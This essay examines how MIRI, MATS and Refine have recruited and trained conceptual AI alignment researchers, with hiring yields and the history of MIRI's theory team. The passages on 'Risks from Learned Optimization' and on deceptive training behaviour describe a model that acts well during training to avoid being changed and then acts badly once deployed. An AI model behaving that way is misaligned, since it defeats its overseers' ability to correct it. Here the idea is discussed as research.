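# Recruiting and training conceptual alignment researchers: the record and what it implies

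## What conceptual alignment research is and why its staffing matters

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems follow human intentions and adhere to human values (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The problem arises because developers train modern AI models on examples and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so a model may learn something other than what they intended. Testing often reveals such faults in present models. Much of the worry concerns later systems capable of serious harm, which nobody can safely test by giving them the chance to cause a disaster. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that the field must therefore rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model, and judge how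 much these reveal about what the system would do if given that chance.

Conceptual alignment research advances mainly by argument, definition and proof, whereas empirical alignment research advances by experiments on existing AI models. Experiments can seldom settle whether conceptual results are right. Alignment researchers have made similar distinctions for some years. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021), for example, divided the field into conceptual and applied research. Since the early 2010s, several organisations have tried to find and train conceptual researchers, but it is hard to establish how many of their trainees went on to do conceptual research independently.

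### An experiment and a definition

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is a particularly tidy example of empirical alignment research. It concerns how well a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, a small-scale version of people supervising machines smarter than they are. In the experiment, a small model teaches a larger one. The score is 0 if the larger model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it performs as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, Anthropic's own model, then worked for five more days, about 800 hours of research in total, and reached 0.97. The success was limited, however. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks that it was not designed for but only 0.47 on coding, and it brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on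 a production model.

One question in conceptual alignment research is what it would mean for one reasoner to justifiably trust another. A person deciding whether to let an AI system act unsupervised needs an answer, and so does an AI system that could rewrite its own code and has to decide whether to leave its future self alone. An experiment cannot supply the definition, since the experimenter would already need one to know what to look for. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) propose that one agent trusts another when, given the opportunity to make any of a stated range of modifications to the other, it does not prefer to make them. They then ask when an agent trusts its own later self in this sense.

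In their first theorem, a policy π is a rule that assigns an action, possibly a self-modification, to every observation the agent might make. For each policy they construct an effective policy, eff(π), which has the same outward behaviour but contains no self-modification. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. It follows that E(u | π) = E(u | eff(π)) for every self-modifying policy π, so an agent that picks the policy with the highest expected utility never does strictly better by modifying itself.

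Anyone with some mathematical training can check this, and it is correct. Demski and colleagues nevertheless call it "not very satisfying". Their agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation, so one decision-maker never has to assess another, and trust plays almost no part in the theorem. A second theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time. It needs the extra assumption that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent. By the paper's own account, this agent trusts itself only because the assumption makes it believe that its decisions are good. The definition of trust is also open to objection, because an agent with no idea which changes would improve its partner will not prefer to make any, and so counts as trusting it. The choice of what to define and what to assume can't be checked line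 by line the way a proof can.

This work belongs to agent foundations, the branch of conceptual research that seeks a mathematical theory of goal-directed reasoners. It began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its questions include what makes something an agent, and how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. The first step in *The Plan*, one researcher's statement of priorities, is to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency", and the second is to build an AI that learns human values. According to *Abram Demski*, MATS's description of the trainee group that Demski mentors, he works this way because intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often on purpose, which makes observations of them hard to generalise. Outside agent foundations, conceptual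 research also includes accounts of how AI systems might become dangerous, and the overall arguments that a given system is safe.

### Experiment, proof, and thinking it over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In much of science, they can test an idea's predictions against data. This is easiest when the goal is to raise a single number, as in Anthropic's study. In mathematics and logic, people check proofs, and they have a good record of doing so even without computers. They can evaluate the remaining research, which Carlsmith calls conceptual, only by thinking and arguing about it, and no later result shows whether they were right.

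Carlsmith argues that this third method is the weakest because of its record. Philosophy, forecasting of the far future and political debate all depend on it, and in all of them disagreement is wide and lasting. Philosophers do often agree on which work is good while disagreeing about the answers, so thinking it over provides some evidence. But it lacks the empirical tests that help other fields correct their mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and as Bowkis and colleagues recount, it took the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 to change their minds. A mistaken argument that an AI system is safe might be refuted only after someone has deployed the system.

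Whether work belongs in Carlsmith's category depends on how its results can be judged, whatever kind of thinking produced them. He grants that ordinary science needs conceptual thought too. For example, a biologist with two conflicting measurements may have to realise that one of the instruments is measuring something else. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test it and check its mathematics. Work can also change category over time. For years, researchers discussed whether a model might behave well in training only in order to deceive, but they had no way to test the idea. They can now test some hypotheses about it experimentally.

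On this account, a single paper often contains both checkable and uncheckable work. *Understanding Trust*, for example, combines checkable theorems with uncheckable definitions. Experiments can also contain both. Anyone can recompute the score in Anthropic's study, but it takes judgement to decide whether a small model teaching a larger one is a fair stand-in for humans supervising a superior intelligence. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) therefore counts designing benchmarks and metrics as closer to conceptual work, even though in practice empirical researchers do it and often find it the hardest part of their job.

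People in the field often call conceptual alignment research preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field with no agreed concepts, methods or standards for judging work. A chemistry student learns from problems that every chemist accepts as solved. Agent foundations has few of these, which is one reason some people doubt that anyone can teach it in the usual way.

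### Why staffing matters now

AI systems do a growing share of the research whose results are easy to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The figure measures running time, but Kahn reported it as research output, which is a larger claim. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

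Alignment research has produced similar results. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that when Claude tried to make a small model less deceptive, it closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score on the chosen benchmarks, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20%. The comparison is loose, because Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. Anthropic's full report contrasts failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception, with alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors through.

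OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of its researchers' effort and to become the bottleneck. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) suggests that automating the measurable tasks could free human researchers to build threat models, design new metrics and interpret surprising results. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) advises funders to stop paying for people who mainly implement and to invest in those who can turn a vague concern into a precise question. Three of the five research agendas Africa considered had not yet found the right precise questions. Africa also concedes that there is little numerical evidence on how well AI can turn vague concerns into precise questions, and has low confidence in the advice to hire many people with this skill.

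By contrast, *Alignment is not solved*, an essay on alignment researcher Jan Leike's blog, says that decisions requiring research taste, the ability to tell which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. That may well be true without contradicting OpenAI's expectation. Suppose that such decisions take 5% of a team's time and that AI cuts the time spent on everything else to a tenth. The decisions would then take about a third of the remaining time. But the hours spent on them would not have grown, so a larger share does not by itself mean that the field needs more people.

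Researchers also disagree about how much conceptual work the field needs. Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a good deal of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that an earlier goal, AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best humans, requires no major conceptual advance that experiments cannot test. If he is right, a modest number of people may be enough for now, with AI systems doing more of the rest later; otherwise, the shortage is already serious. In either case, the number of researchers is a poor guide to how much good conceptual work the field can do. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep making most of the important hard-to-check judgements in the early stages of automation, and their paper is largely about how unreliable human judgement is on such tasks. Moving competent experimenters into this work adds little unless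 they turn out to be good at it.

### Where a supply of researchers can fail

Between a capable stranger to the field and a working conceptual researcher lie six stages, and a shortage can start at any of them.

1. Attracting people. Those with the right abilities may never hear of the work, or may prefer a career in mathematics, philosophy or machine learning.
2. Selecting them. The mix of abilities is unusual: MATS describes fit with Demski's group as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill, so that a near-zero in either ruins the product. A strong mathematician with no philosophy may be unable to see which theorems are worth proving.
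3. Training. Trainees have to learn to choose problems as well as solve them. The theory track at MATS, a ten-week research fellowship, looks for people willing to take on problems where "the right formalization is itself part of the work".
4. Supervision. Only someone who can already judge such work can tell a trainee that a promising definition leads nowhere, and those people are few and have research of their own. Demski's default is an hour a week with each trainee, plus a two-hour group meeting.
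5. Paid posts. A trainee who is ready for independent work needs an employer or funder willing to pay for results that may take years and that outsiders cannot easily assess.
6. Retention. Some of those who succeed later move to other work, or stop.

Losses compound across stages. If half of the trainees drop out at each of the third, fourth and fifth stages, only one in eight is left, although no single stage looks disastrous. It can also be hard to tell which stage is at fault. Africa mentions difficulty filling theory positions at Google DeepMind. This could mean too few good candidates apply or the organisation is reluctant to commit the posts, and these problems call for opposite remedies.

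### Yield and the trouble with measuring it

The natural measure of a training programme is its yield, the share of participants who become independent conceptual researchers. An independent researcher can choose and pursue conceptual problems without close supervision. Retention is the share of these researchers still doing such work some years later.

Yield is hard to measure, partly because the groups are small. If a programme takes ten people and one succeeds, the usual 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. So a second programme with three successes out of ten may be no better.

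Someone then has to decide which trainees have succeeded. Carlsmith observes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so two fair-minded judges could count different successes among the same ten careers. Employment is easier to count, but a former trainee with a job in alignment may be running experiments under a manager's direction rather than doing conceptual research. Counting publications misses people whose work is slow, and MATS expects many of its theory fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends. A count taken after six months will tend to be too low, while one taken after five years also depends on how many people stayed in the field.

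The hardest problem is the lack of a comparison group. Programmes choose the applicants who already look most promising, and some of these would have become researchers anyway. Rejected applicants make a poor comparison because they looked weaker to begin with. Only a lottery among near-equal candidates would separate a programme's effect from what its participants brought to it. Without one, a programme may have a high yield mainly through good selection rather than good teaching, or a low yield only because it took chances on unproven people.

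## MIRI: workshops, a hiring drive and the end of its theory team

Between 2012 and 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a team of theorists, hired engineers to work with them, gave up on its main project and parted with the theorists. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had worked on alignment alone from 2000 to 2004. The organisation later put most of its effort into public outreach, under its former name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

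In 2012 MIRI's leaders set out to build a small team of exceptionally able mathematicians who were deeply concerned about the risks from AI. They thought this was worth doing even if the team ended up belonging elsewhere. *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, a list of ideas from that year, proposed sponsoring events such as the International Math Olympiad and making sure every interested student had someone to talk to next. It also proposed publishing a set of open problems interesting enough to attract people who didn't think AI was dangerous.

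### Research workshops, 2012–2015

The first research workshop, in November 2012, brought three outsiders to Berkeley to work with Yudkowsky for a week. They found a partial way round Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own truth. Encouraged, the organisation moved its main effort from outreach to research in early 2013, renamed itself MIRI, and held five more workshops that year.

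Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the workshops were meant to find people worth hiring, introduce others to the problems and make some progress on them. Each began with a day or two of tutorials, after which participants worked on open problems with people already familiar with those problems. The April workshop lasted three weeks and covered as many problems as possible, partly so that MIRI could see who was likely to contribute later.

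MIRI received 227 serious applications through an online form between June and December 2013. By the end of the year it had processed 180 of them and judged 60 applicants promising, 23 of whom had already attended a workshop. About half of those 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. A total of 35 researchers attended workshops that year. Almost all were under 30, and fifteen had PhDs, mostly in mathematics, but only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above.

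Muehlhauser had hoped that more of them would work on the problems independently. He drew two lessons that are hard to reconcile. The first was that outsiders could do much of the research as ordinary logic or computer science, without caring about AI risk. The second was that the people who had contributed most thought about the problems in terms of AI risk, because someone writing for a mathematics journal could spend all day on a nearby question of no use for safety. The second lesson counts against recruiting through attractive problems alone. It does not show that concern about AI makes people better at the work, since the most concerned people had also spent the most time on it.

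The recruitment plan worked fastest with Nate Soares, a Google employee. He studied several textbooks from a reading list that MIRI had put online, which brought his mathematics up to the level he needed for the December 2013 workshop. MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. In MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* he recalls writing a dozen papers over the following year, half of them as primary author. Six were for MIRI's technical agenda, its first published list of research problems. In mid-2015 he became executive director and moved out of research, although the research team had only three members, including him, at the start of that year.

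### How many participants MIRI hired

MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists participants by name, so one can trace what they did later. Excluding Yudkowsky, 34 people attended at least one workshop in 2013. At the end of that year, MIRI expected to hire two of them (6%). By the end of 2017, six (18%) had joined its research staff: Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Abram Demski.

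Most of the six joined long after their first workshop. According to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch started work between March and September 2015, roughly two years after first attending. Demski came to a workshop in July 2013, was a paid associate by 2015 and became a full member of the team only in 2016. For these people, the workshop began a long acquaintance in which both sides could see whether the work suited them, and a week of tutorials could not have given them the same evidence.

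In the summer of 2015 MIRI held six more workshops, each lasting three days. Of the 35 people who attended for the first time, two later joined the research staff. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at UCLA, started seven months after his first workshop, and Sam Eisenstat had joined by November 2017. The fall from six in 34 to two in 35 may be chance, since a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time if the underlying rates were equal. The earlier group had also spent longer with MIRI's researchers and had two more years to join.

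| Group | People not yet on the staff | Later joined the research staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 workshops | 34 | 6 | 18% |
| 2015 workshops, newcomers only | 35 | 2 | 6% |
| 2015 Summer Fellows Program | at least 14 | 3, two of them part-time | at most 21% |
| 2016 Summer Fellows Program | 14 | at least 1 | at least 7% |

The workshops together produced eight hires from 69 people, or about one in nine. Adding the rows for the Summer Fellows Program to this total would double-count Demski, who took part in both, and probably Garrabrant too.

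Hiring is also only a rough measure of what the workshops produced. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the 2015 newcomers, worked with MIRI as an associate rather than a full-time employee, and the large separate body of theory she developed is clearly independent conceptual research. Others were already independent when they came. Wei Dai, for example, had been publishing ideas on decision theory for years, so his independence wasn't a result of the workshops. Some participants became prominent elsewhere. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter noted that Paul Christiano had become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and that Jan Leike had just left OpenAI, where he had co-led the alignment team. Both had attended MIRI workshops in 2013, Leike while at the University of Freiburg, but how much the workshops affected either career is unknown.

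### The Summer Fellows Program

MIRI ran the Summer Fellows Program with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. The first program, in 2015, lasted three weeks. The organisers had said they would hold it only if they found at least 14 good participants, so the table gives an upper limit for the share hired.

MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes how the second program taught its 14 participants, who ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors and startup founders. It began with a four-day CFAR retreat. After a day's rest, participants took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and then worked on research problems in groups for three days. They spent the last three days practicing forecasting, talking individually with MIRI's researchers and planning future work. Counting the course, participants spent five of the 16 days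 on the research itself.

Five days is enough to find out whether someone enjoys the problems and has a feel for them, but much too short for anyone to learn to choose good ones. MIRI did not claim otherwise. Its stated aims were to develop problem-solving skills and mathematical intuition and to give a crash course in its current projects, with hiring as a useful by-product. MIRI (2016) announced that summer that Demski would join the team after taking part in the programme. He had been involved for three years by then, so his hiring is weak evidence of what the programme itself could do.

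By the end of 2016 MIRI was finding it hard to hire researchers, even though its funding had grown. It had raised about $2.3 million that year, 44% more than the year before, but had seven research fellows and assistant fellows against a target of about ten. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports that the organisation put off hiring a specialist in type theory, a branch of logic used in programming languages, to concentrate on recruiting other researchers. MIRI also lost a $75,000 grant for a joint project with Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, because no suitable candidate filled the postdoctoral position in time.

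### Logical induction

The same year, a recent recruit, Garrabrant, produced what MIRI considered possibly its most significant technical result so far. He had joined the staff in December 2015 and had been working on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

Two requirements seem reasonable. First, probabilities should respect known logical relations. A calculation can't output both 3 and 7, so the probabilities of those results should add up to at most 1, even before anyone runs it. Second, probabilities should respect patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of π should expect 8 and 3 to appear equally often, even though nobody has proved that they do. In 2015 MIRI had a separate algorithm for each requirement, and the two seemed incompatible.

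Garrabrant's solution treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the reasoner sets the prices. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices of "it outputs 3" and "it outputs 7" kept adding up to more than a dollar, a trader could make a sure profit by repeatedly selling both shares. A trader who had noticed a pattern in the digits of π could also profit from prices that persistently failed to reflect it. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit must therefore meet both requirements in the long run, and Garrabrant gave an algorithm for such a reasoner.

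Logical induction also solved several outstanding problems about how a reasoner can trust its own future judgements, although it was not designed to do so. MIRI had made no major advance on that subject since late 2012 and had planned to give it a lower priority in 2016. It had predicted "limited" progress on the subject for the year and afterwards rated the progress "modest-to-strong". It had also predicted modest progress on making AI systems tolerant of errors in their design, but afterwards rated that progress limited. An organisation that cannot predict which of its own problems it will solve within a year will also struggle to predict which recruits will be most valuable.

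Outsiders were less impressed by MIRI's research as a whole. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found the work especially difficult to evaluate, so it arranged a lengthy review of five papers and results on agent foundations from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. It then recommended a $500,000 grant for other reasons, "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". MIRI acknowledged that the reviews were generally quite critical and hoped that further discussion would bring the two sides closer. The disagreement affects any measure of MIRI's yield, since a reader who agreed with the reviewers would count fewer successes than MIRI did.

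### Hiring engineers, 2017–2019

At the end of 2017 MIRI announced that it wanted "around ten new research staff over the next two years". It was now looking for software engineers as well as mathematicians.

Soares explained why in the 2018 strategy update. Until then, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to add an unusual kind of mathematician, whose research taste had to match its own very closely. In 2017 it had begun new lines of work that involved writing software to test its researchers' intuitions. The most ambitious aim was to find a new foundation for machine learning that would be transparent from the start. This would be an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which most modern AI systems learn. Soares believed that good engineers from varied backgrounds could contribute to the new work, and that their research taste no longer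 had to match MIRI's so closely. A recruit needed roughly the ability of a top Google programmer, but not a PhD, a background in machine learning or research experience.

Much of the new work was in Haskell, a programming language with a strict type system that lets the computer reject many faulty programs before they run. Soares advertised this to recruits as clear feedback, since code either passes the check or doesn't. For a programmer, that is a real advantage over working on definitions. But the check only establishes that the parts of a program fit together. In practice, Soares, Yudkowsky and a few others still had to judge whether the program brought anyone closer to a safe AI system.

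MIRI and CFAR looked for these people through a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. Each lasted four and a half days, with all expenses paid, and combined discussion of AI risk with CFAR's reasoning exercises. Admission depended on whether Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist, thought an applicant would probably meet MIRI's technical hiring standard. The Summer Fellows Program continued once a year for mathematicians. A MIRI organiser posting as colm described it as two weeks long and suited to people interested in the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In 2018 it took 30 fellows, and MIRI also took six summer interns.

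By December 2019 the drive had nearly reached its target. MIRI (2019) reported eight additional research staff and a ninth due in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. MIRI had run eight AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops that year and planned ten for 2020. Hires and job trials typically came from these workshops, although some participants went to other AI safety organisations instead. Even if all eight new staff had come through the workshops, each workshop would have produced at most about one hire.

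Few of the new staff were clearly theorists. MIRI's announcement describes five recent arrivals. Jeremy Schlatter had been a software engineer at Google and OpenAI, and Edward Kmett was a well-known Haskell programmer who wanted to design better programming languages. Evan Hubinger had published his own conceptual research agenda. The other two are harder to classify. Seraphina Nix was finishing a mathematics degree and had done some machine learning research, while Rafe Kennedy had studied physics and philosophy, worked at a data science startup and then researched existential risk independently. So between one and three of the five were theorists. If the five were typical, the nine hires included perhaps two to five people who might become independent conceptual researchers, and the hiring drive looks far less like a solution to the shortage of theorists than it does from the headline figure.

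### Secrecy and how newcomers learned

In 2018 MIRI also decided to keep most of its new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. Its leaders worried that insights into building understandable AI systems might also help people build more powerful ones. They also thought secrecy would help the research. Researchers had reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where they didn't have to consider in advance whether each new idea was safe to share.

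Soares conceded that this would make recruitment harder. People outside MIRI could no longer read its latest work and try to extend it, so MIRI could no longer find good collaborators that way. He expected the drawbacks to be substantial and hoped that workshops and internships would make up for some of them. But MIRI could learn much less about a person in a workshop of less than five days than it had learned about LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Demski over two or three years.

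Newcomers who got in had a good deal of freedom. MIRI described its management as flat and said that it expected researchers to form their own views of the alignment problem. In its mathematical research especially, people followed their own taste and did not have to agree. This freedom helps beginners less than people who already have a good idea of what to work on, unless experienced colleagues explain to them why one problem is better than another.

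*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) is one of the few accounts from inside MIRI. Demski wrote that his experience had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He wrote that people at MIRI had assumed something would happen if they came up with something good enough, but he never knew what. He also thought secret research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets, though he noted that some colleagues believed the opposite.

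He gave this account a few weeks after losing his job, and he was describing research in general rather than the training of beginners. Still, the loss of outside feedback probably hurts beginners most. An established researcher such as Demski could publish some of his work and had developed his judgement over several years of open research. A new engineer on a private project had only a few colleagues to learn from, and if they were wrong about the whole project, nobody outside could tell them. The reports in favour of secrecy were also impressions from people doing the work, so neither side had much evidence.

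### The 2020 reversal

In the December 2019 announcement, Soares already warned that progress had been slower than expected, and he wrote that he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion. Still, he felt less confused each week and expected exciting results reasonably soon. MIRI concluded that more staff would speed up the work and planned to add about ten people by the end of 2021.

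One year later, MIRI changed course. MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The project's slow pace also mattered, because they thought very capable AI systems might arrive soon and that it was worth switching to a project with a better chance of finishing in time.

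MIRI's spending had risen from around $6 million in 2019 to just over $7.4 million, mainly because of hiring and the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Some people who had worked on the project left because MIRI was moving away from the work they were particularly suited for. Others tried to rescue parts of the project or began different experiments. MIRI did not say how many left.

The hiring drive had therefore nearly met its numerical target without solving the problem it was meant to solve. None of Soares's three possible explanations was a shortage of staff. In hindsight, MIRI had recruited engineers for a research direction whose soundness was still in doubt, and many of them depended on that direction for their work. Conceptual researchers with their own agendas depended on it less. Garrabrant, Demski, Kosoy and Hubinger all published work in 2020, and MIRI named Garrabrant's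 and Kosoy's as its most interesting public research of the year. Garrabrant's was about how to describe an agent when the boundary between it and its surroundings depends on how one divides up the situation. Kosoy's, with Alex Appel, was about how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one is considering.

Appel also rose through MIRI's programmes. He attended a two-day introductory workshop in March 2017, while at the University of Nevada, Reno, and a workshop for research interns in July 2018. Two years later he co-authored a new theoretical framework, but a count of full-time hires would not include him.

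### "Embedded Agency" and "Risks from Learned Optimization"

Two publications from the years of the hiring drive widely influenced how people in the field describe their problems. One is "Embedded Agency" (2018), by Garrabrant and Demski. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on, whereas standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as outside the world, like a person playing a video game. Because the system is smaller than the world, it can't hold a complete model of it. It also has to reason about itself, and its own parts may work against each other. Much of the paper shows how familiar theories fail under these conditions. Its main value is in stating the problems clearly, and Garrabrant and Demski don't claim to have solved them.

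"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant, considers what happens if training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Developers choose the goal used in training, but the model might end up with a different one that happened to produce good results on the training examples. Such a model could behave well in training, perhaps deliberately to avoid being changed, and badly afterwards. MIRI reported that Garrabrant considered the paper about as important as "Embedded Agency" in explaining the main difficulties of alignment. Researchers later ran experiments on some of its hypotheses, which makes it an unusually clear case of conceptual work preparing the ground for empirical work.

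This paper's connection with MIRI's internship is better documented than its connection with the summer programme, which people sometimes credit for it. Hubinger appears among the MIRI participants at the interns' workshop of July 2018 and joined the permanent staff the following year. MIRI's 2019 description of the paper does not mention the Summer Fellows Program, which had 30 fellows in the summer of his internship. Some of the authors may have met there, but that would not show that five days or so of teaching had made them capable of writing the paper.

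Garrabrant led the work on logical induction and co-wrote MIRI's other two best-known successes, so the average number of hires per participant is less informative than it looks. A workshop series that finds one researcher like him among 35 newcomers may be well worth its cost, even if the other 34 never do any alignment research. The workshops' success also depended heavily on luck, because MIRI might easily have run the same six workshops in 2015 without him.

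Hubinger was soon training others too. In 2020 he mentored Mark Xu and Adam Shimi, who divided alignment research into conceptual and applied work the next year. Xu and Shimi both published analyses under his guidance.

### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 and reduced its alignment research. In January 2024 it announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy. MIRI (2024) explained in its April newsletter that it had grown more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development.

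At the end of June 2024, Garrabrant, Demski and the rest of the agent foundations team left. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that this kind of work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it a separate group that would raise its own money while MIRI handled its legal and financial administration. They decided to part ways, while praising the team's work over many years.

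The theorists lost their posts mainly because the people who controlled the budget no longer believed in the research, not because money was short. MIRI (2024) reported in its end-of-year update that it had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019, partly because it had cut back its alignment research. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and up to $7 million in 2025, when it planned to hire more people for communications and technical governance work. A conceptual researcher at a small organisation is very vulnerable if those who control the budget change their minds, because there is no agreed measure of progress with which to defend the work.

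Some readers of the newsletter found the decision odd. One pointed out that a halt to AI development is valuable because of what people do with the extra time, and that agent foundations seems an obvious way to use it. MIRI's strategy update from January had partly answered this. It said that Soares and Yudkowsky believed people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent (MIRI, 2024). On that view, theory done before then is unlikely to succeed. A MIRI employee who replied in the discussion was less categorical. He thought it was good that the research existed, but said that the leadership as a whole did not have enough hope in it to keep funding it.

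Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed his mind after talking to the team. He decided that the team would be better off in an institution devoted to its own subject, and had begun helping its members look for one. They had not agreed on a leader or a shared research agenda, so the most likely first step seemed to be an organisation that hosted individual researchers. MIRI had let its theorists follow their own judgement, which helped produce original work but may have contributed to their lack of a common project to offer a new funder.

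Demski spent much of the first half of 2024 dealing with the decision and then applying for grants and jobs. A little over a month after leaving, he still had no funding. He opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters make regular payments, because he would rather have many people pay him directly than repeatedly justify his work in grant applications. He did not expect it to become his main income. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he did. The theory of trust he published with Hsia and Rapoport the next year came out of that research.

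In spring 2026 MATS listed Demski as an independent researcher. It has since listed him as a mentor to its trainees and as a research scientist at AFFINE, a small alignment organisation. Applicants to work with him must be able to read and write proofs, and MATS mentions familiarity with logical induction, a result that another workshop recruit obtained, as an advantage. So thirteen years after his first MIRI workshop, Demski is still doing conceptual research and is teaching newcomers to build on that result.

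Of the four research fellows MIRI hired in 2015, two had left by November 2017, when Critch was at UC Berkeley and Taylor was working independently. Garrabrant stayed until the team ended. Hubinger moved to Anthropic, where he works on alignment with much greater access to large models than MIRI could have given him. The members who left in 2024 to work on their own no longer appear on an institution's staff page, so the team's retention is hard to calculate. Duleba, a former MIRI manager, wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* in 2026 that MIRI still does some alignment research, though it is a much smaller part of its activities than before.

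## Refine: a 2022 attempt to produce researchers with their own agendas

MIRI mostly recruited people to work on problems its leaders had already chosen. Adam Shimi, whom Hubinger had mentored in 2020, wanted people who would choose new ones. From August to October 2022 he ran a programme called Refine at Conjecture, a young London company working on alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, financed it. The five participants got travel, housing and a stipend, advertised at about $3,000 a month after tax.

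Shimi called Refine a research incubator, after the incubators that help founders start companies. He wanted more conceptual researchers like John Wentworth, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and Steve Byrnes, who each had their own agenda, and he wanted the new agendas to be radically different from the existing ones.

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that no current approach looked likely to solve the whole alignment problem. It also argued from the history of science that hard discoveries usually come from combining partial evidence from many different approaches, so even a failed approach can be what it called a productive mistake. Its examples included electrolysis and the chemists' theory of atoms. Chemists eventually learned from experiments which mistakes were useful, but ideas in conceptual alignment research have to be judged by argument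 alone, so a wider range of ideas also gives somebody more to judge.

### What keeps newcomers out

Shimi blamed the lack of variety partly on how the field trained people. MATS, for example, placed trainees under established researchers. The trainees learned a lot, but they also absorbed their mentors' assumptions about what the problem was, which made it hard for them to explore a very different approach.

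Shimi also thought that candidates and programme organisers overestimated what a conceptual researcher needs to know. He argued that knowing a few key ideas mattered more than having read all the earlier literature, that much good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy, and that people without a background in machine learning could learn what they needed as they went. This seems to conflict with Demski's requirement that his MATS trainees be able to read and write proofs. Both may be right about different work, since agent foundations needs much more mathematics than, say, an account of how AI systems might become dangerous.

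The remaining obstacle was a lack of feedback. Even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum, the website where many of them post their work, and newcomers got almost none. Most feedback came from asking other researchers directly, and beginners usually didn't know any. Without feedback, Shimi wrote, people struggle to stay motivated or to make sure their work bears on the core problem.

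This obstacle is hard to remove without worsening the problem of inherited assumptions, because the people best able to give feedback are the established researchers whose assumptions newcomers pick up. Shimi proposed what he called a generalist mentor, who could see the merits and flaws of almost any approach without steering people towards one. This would also save specialists' time. He was the only such mentor for the first group.

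### Twelve weeks of ideas and criticism

Shimi selected participants first for being "relentlessly resourceful", then for their access to unusual ideas, and last for their understanding of alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already had deep contact with the field, two had thought about alignment a good deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia.

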